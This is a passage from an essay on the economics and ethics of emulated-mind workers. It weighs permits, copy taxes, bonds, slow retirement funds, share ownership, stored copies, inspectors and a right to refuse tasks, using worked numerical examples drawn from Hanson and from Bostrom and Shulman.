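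A government could issue 2,500 permits, which would raise the wage to $20. A permanent permit would then let one copy earn $10 a year above her running cost, so at 5 per cent interest it would be worth $200. If the government auctions the permits, investors will pay about that much and charge the copies $10 a year to use them, leaving the copies as poor as before. Permits help workers only if the workers own them and can't pledge them to a lender.

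Hanson preferred taxing copies to forbidding them, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. A tax of $10 a year on each running copy doubles the cost of running one, so copying again stops at 2,500 workers and a wage of $20. But the tax takes everything the workers have left after running costs, and Hanson admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, it takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich. Sharing the $25,000 raised equally among all copies would cancel the tax, and copying would resume. To prevent this, the money would have to go to a fixed group, such as everyone who was running when the tax began.

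Shulman and Bostrom also suggest making prospective parents post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. For a bookkeeper, the bond could be $200, which would cover her running cost permanently. If it also paid out when she *chose* not to work, it would reduce coercion much more than permits or taxes would. However, makers would copy only people they expected never to claim, which favours the most willing workers. And $200 is ten times the price of the computer she runs on, so mainly rich clans and firms could afford to make copies.

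### Looking inside the computers

Enforcing any of this requires knowing which emulations are running. Bostrom and Shulman say that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers, which would have to be monitored. They compare this to child protection, because someone could create, imprison or mistreat a digital mind in secret. If most work happens inside computers, minimum wages and safety rules have to apply there too.

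Searching an emulated worker's computer means searching both her home and her mind. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest an inspector who is a digital mind with full access, who reports only whether there is criminal activity and then discards its memories of the visit. The inspector's code could be public so that anyone could check it. Hanson proposes something similar with short-term copies of police officers. If the inspector is an emulation, she is also a short-term copy, and her own pay and consent deserve scrutiny too.

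The inspectors' wages would be affordable. One inspector for every 100 workers means 25 inspectors at $20 a year each, or $500 in total, half a per cent of output. The greater danger is that an authority able to enter any machine could also pause, copy or read the people inside, as workers fear their hosts will do. Published code protects them only if they can verify that it is the code running. Searches would also miss some activities, since Bostrom and Shulman expect cryptography to make them easier to hide.

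Inspectors who find illegal copies can't delete them without killing people. But if they find 100 hidden copies of one bookkeeper and let them work, everyone's wage falls from $20 to $19.61 and the clan that broke the law gains 100 working members. It would be better to charge the maker and subtract the 100 from the clan's future permits. Bostrom and Shulman reach a related conclusion about groups whose members would willingly sacrifice themselves. Personal punishment wouldn't deter such people, so the law might have to penalise their creators or frustrate the group's aims.

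### Retiring on 20 cents

A worker could stop working with much less than $200 if she slowed down, and Hanson expects this option to keep some poor emulations out of slavery. Running her at a thousandth of her usual speed costs one cent a year, so 20 cents invested at 5 per cent interest would pay for it indefinitely. An employer could provide the 20 cents through a one-time bonus of 2 per cent of a year's wage.

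In return she gets 8.76 hours of experience a year. The same 20 cents would buy 175 hours at full speed, or about a week. Running slowly spreads the hours out so that interest can pay for more of them, though each hour is no cheaper. It takes her 20 years to get more experience than someone who spent all the money in the first week.

The 20 cents leaves out memory, though. Adding a fixed yearly cost for it changes the sum she needs:

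| Yearly cost of memory | Fund at 1% interest | Fund at 5% | Fund at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| 1 cent | $2.00 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| 10 cents | $11.00 | $2.20 | $0.55 |
| 50 cents | $51.00 | $10.20 | $2.55 |

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of an AI's running budget on storing it. That would be one cent a year here, but it is a suggestion for what developers should spend, not an estimate of what storing a brain costs. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, which implies that storage is very cheap. A running mind needs usable memory as well as an archive, but at a thousandth of normal speed, her memory could be slow and cheap. Somewhere between 40 cents and a few dollars seems a safer guess than 20 cents.

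Interest is harder to predict. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use a standard formula for long-term interest rates after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, g is expected growth and σ measures how strongly growth affects the rate. The numerical example assumes no growth, so its 5 per cent comes entirely from ρ. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, as Hanson expects, interest could be far higher and the fund needed far smaller. But ρ includes the probability of death, so a high rate may mean that investors fear a disaster that could also destroy the retiree.

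Security is the weakest of the assumptions. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property keep their historical frequency but happen on digital timescales, anyone hoping for a normal human lifespan would have to survive an implausible number of them. A slow retiree needs a thousand calendar years to experience one. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a war, a thief or a bankrupt host will end her, she can expect to last about another century and experience about five weeks. If the chance is 5 per cent, she can expect no more experience than if she had spent the 20 cents at once. Hanson roughly guesses that the era of emulations might last only a year or two, in which she would experience less than 18 hours.

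The prospect improves if workers normally run fast. Hanson told io9 that the typical office emulation might run at a thousand times human speed. If she retired at a thousandth of that speed, she would run at ordinary human speed, so she could live among biological humans and experience a full year every calendar year. However, her $10 would then pay for a thousand subjective years of work, and a 2 per cent bonus would equal the pay for twenty of those years.

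### Whether nine hours a year is an acceptable alternative

A firm might claim that a bookkeeper with 20 cents has a reasonable alternative to the job, so nobody is forcing her to take it. But if her husband keeps running at normal speed, he will live through a year during what feels to her like one working day. After her first week he will be twenty years older, and she will understand the world around her less each time she looks at it.

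Slow retirement is better than deletion, and two changes would improve it. Friends who retired together at the same speed would still have each other's company, at the same cost per head. A right to speed up again when pay improves would make slow running more like a long pause with some leisure in it. Without company or a right to speed up again, slow retirement doesn't seem acceptable in Olsaretti's sense, because continued existence is unlikely to be the only need on an objective list. A worker who takes a job only to avoid such a retirement still isn't choosing voluntarily, although her employer can no longer threaten to end her life.

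For short-term copies, the exit costs much more than a 2 per cent bonus. Running a copy for one day costs 2.7 cents, while retiring her costs 20 cents, about seven times as much. The firm that made 1,000 copies for one day would need $200 to retire them. If bookkeepers earn $100 a year, the day's work is worth $247 more than it costs to run the copies, so the firm could pay for their retirement and have $47 left. If bookkeepers earn $10 a year, the work is worth only what the copies cost to run, and no money is left to retire them. A law that guaranteed slow retirement to every copy would therefore nearly abolish one-day copies in low-paid trades. People who object to making someone for one day's work may think that a good reason to pass it.

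### Owning part of the hardware

In 1994 Hanson advised ordinary humans to prepare for emulations by exchanging part of their future wages for other assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations. He thought the income from those assets could more than replace their lost wages. The same plan could work for the earliest emulated workers. If the land, machinery and energy supply bring in $10,000 a year when there are only 100 workers, they are worth $200,000 at 5 per cent interest. A worker who buys a thousandth of them for $200 gets $10 a year at first. Copying then ruins her wage but raises her income from the shares, which reaches $100 a year once there are 10,000 workers. Sellers who saw this coming would ask for more, perhaps as much as $2,000 if they expected the copies very soon.

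A copy made after the wage has fallen to $10 can't afford shares, so somebody would have to give them to her. An income of $10 for each of 10,000 workers would take the owners' entire $100,000. As with any equal share, the gain disappears if every new copy can claim one, so a copy's shares would have to come from her original. Workers in trouble would also be tempted to sell their shares. A law against selling would preserve their income, but it would also stop a worker from using her only savings if her host doubled its price.

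If an emulated worker owned shares that paid her running cost, she could refuse a bad job, and the objection to unequal ownership would be answered. Her host could still pause her, even if she owned part of a power station.

### Paying stored copies later

Bostrom and Shulman think some early AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public. Developers could save those AIs' states and compensate them once it was safe. A firm could similarly put money in trust for each emulated worker it stops running, store her file and restart her when the money has grown. At 5 per cent interest, 20 cents becomes $200 in about 142 years, enough to run her at full speed from then on. She wouldn't notice the wait. But if storing her file costs one cent a year, that uses up the interest and the 20 cents never grows. If each file has a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year, only about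 a quarter of the workers would ever be restarted.

For AIs, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a method that takes less storage: keeping enough information to reconstruct the final state exactly. For a one-day copy, that could mean keeping the morning's file, which she shares with 999 others, and a record of everything she saw and heard. Reconstructing her would mean running the day again, and Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running a program twice produces twice as much experience. A copy whose day was miserable would therefore have to live through it again before receiving her compensation.

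Storage makes deletion less final and lets someone eventually ask the worker whether she approves of what the firm did. But it doesn't make her original agreement valid, and a promise of money in 142 years is a poor response to a threat made today. The comparison with AIs is also imperfect, because the reason for delaying their compensation is a temporary danger, whereas a firm could keep postponing fair pay for as long as it had competitors. At the least, the firm should put the money in a trust immediately, since the firm may no longer exist when she wakes.

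### A right to refuse tasks

A worker could also have the right to refuse a task without losing her file. If one copy in a thousand refuses, the firm loses a day's work worth at most 27 cents and pays perhaps another 20 cents for her retirement. The right therefore costs the firm almost nothing when the terms are tolerable, but a great deal when most copies would refuse them, and the law should discourage terms that most would refuse.

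An employer could evade a right to refuse by starting one copy after another until one happened to agree. To prevent this, the law would have to track refusals by offer as well as by copy. After ten refusals from copies of the same saved file, for example, the firm might have to improve the terms before asking again. Bostrom and Shulman suggest another safeguard, which is to let an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of a later modification and veto it. A bookkeeper who loved her evenings off could then object to an edit that made her successor love only work, though her approval wouldn't count as her successor's consent.

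These rights do more for valid consent than a higher wage would. But they leave pay at $10, and a worker who refuses every task still needs someone to pay for her computing.

### When the work moves elsewhere

A country that adopts expensive rules may lose the work to places without them. Suppose a country and its neighbour each have half of the land, machinery and energy supply, but only the first sets a minimum wage, of $20. It employs 1,250 people, and its owners get $25,000 a year. The neighbour employs 5,000 people at $10, and its owners get $50,000. Owners in the first country can double their income from any machine they can move across the border. The neighbour's owners also have twice as much to reinvest, which is why Hanson expects permissive places to grow until they dominate the world.

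Moving isn't always easy, and land can't move at all. Hanson calculates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet naturally in virtual reality, so a fast bookkeeper can't serve a distant client without awkward delays. But the client could move too, and a whole city might eventually follow. A country with many customers could instead apply its rules to everything sold there, if it could inspect the foreign computers.

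The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. A $20 minimum wage costs the owners in the original example $50,000 a year, so it probably needs an agreement between countries. Bostrom and Shulman likewise prefer multilateral action to rules that leave the most ethical AI developers or countries unable to compete. They suggest that "treaty bots", minds built to enforce an agreement, might help governments that distrust each other. Such minds would be better at enforcing agreements than at getting governments to sign them. Clans of self-sacrificing copies spread over several countries could still evade any one country's laws.

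Giving workers their files, storing those who refuse and letting workers change hosts would cost very little, so one country could probably act alone. It could also give all 10,000 of its year-round workers slow retirement for a one-time total of $2,000, or somewhat more with memory included. If it offered the same retirement to any emulation arriving from abroad, it could run a million refugees for $10,000 a year plus memory. But it would have to turn away the millions of extra copies that someone might make just to send there.
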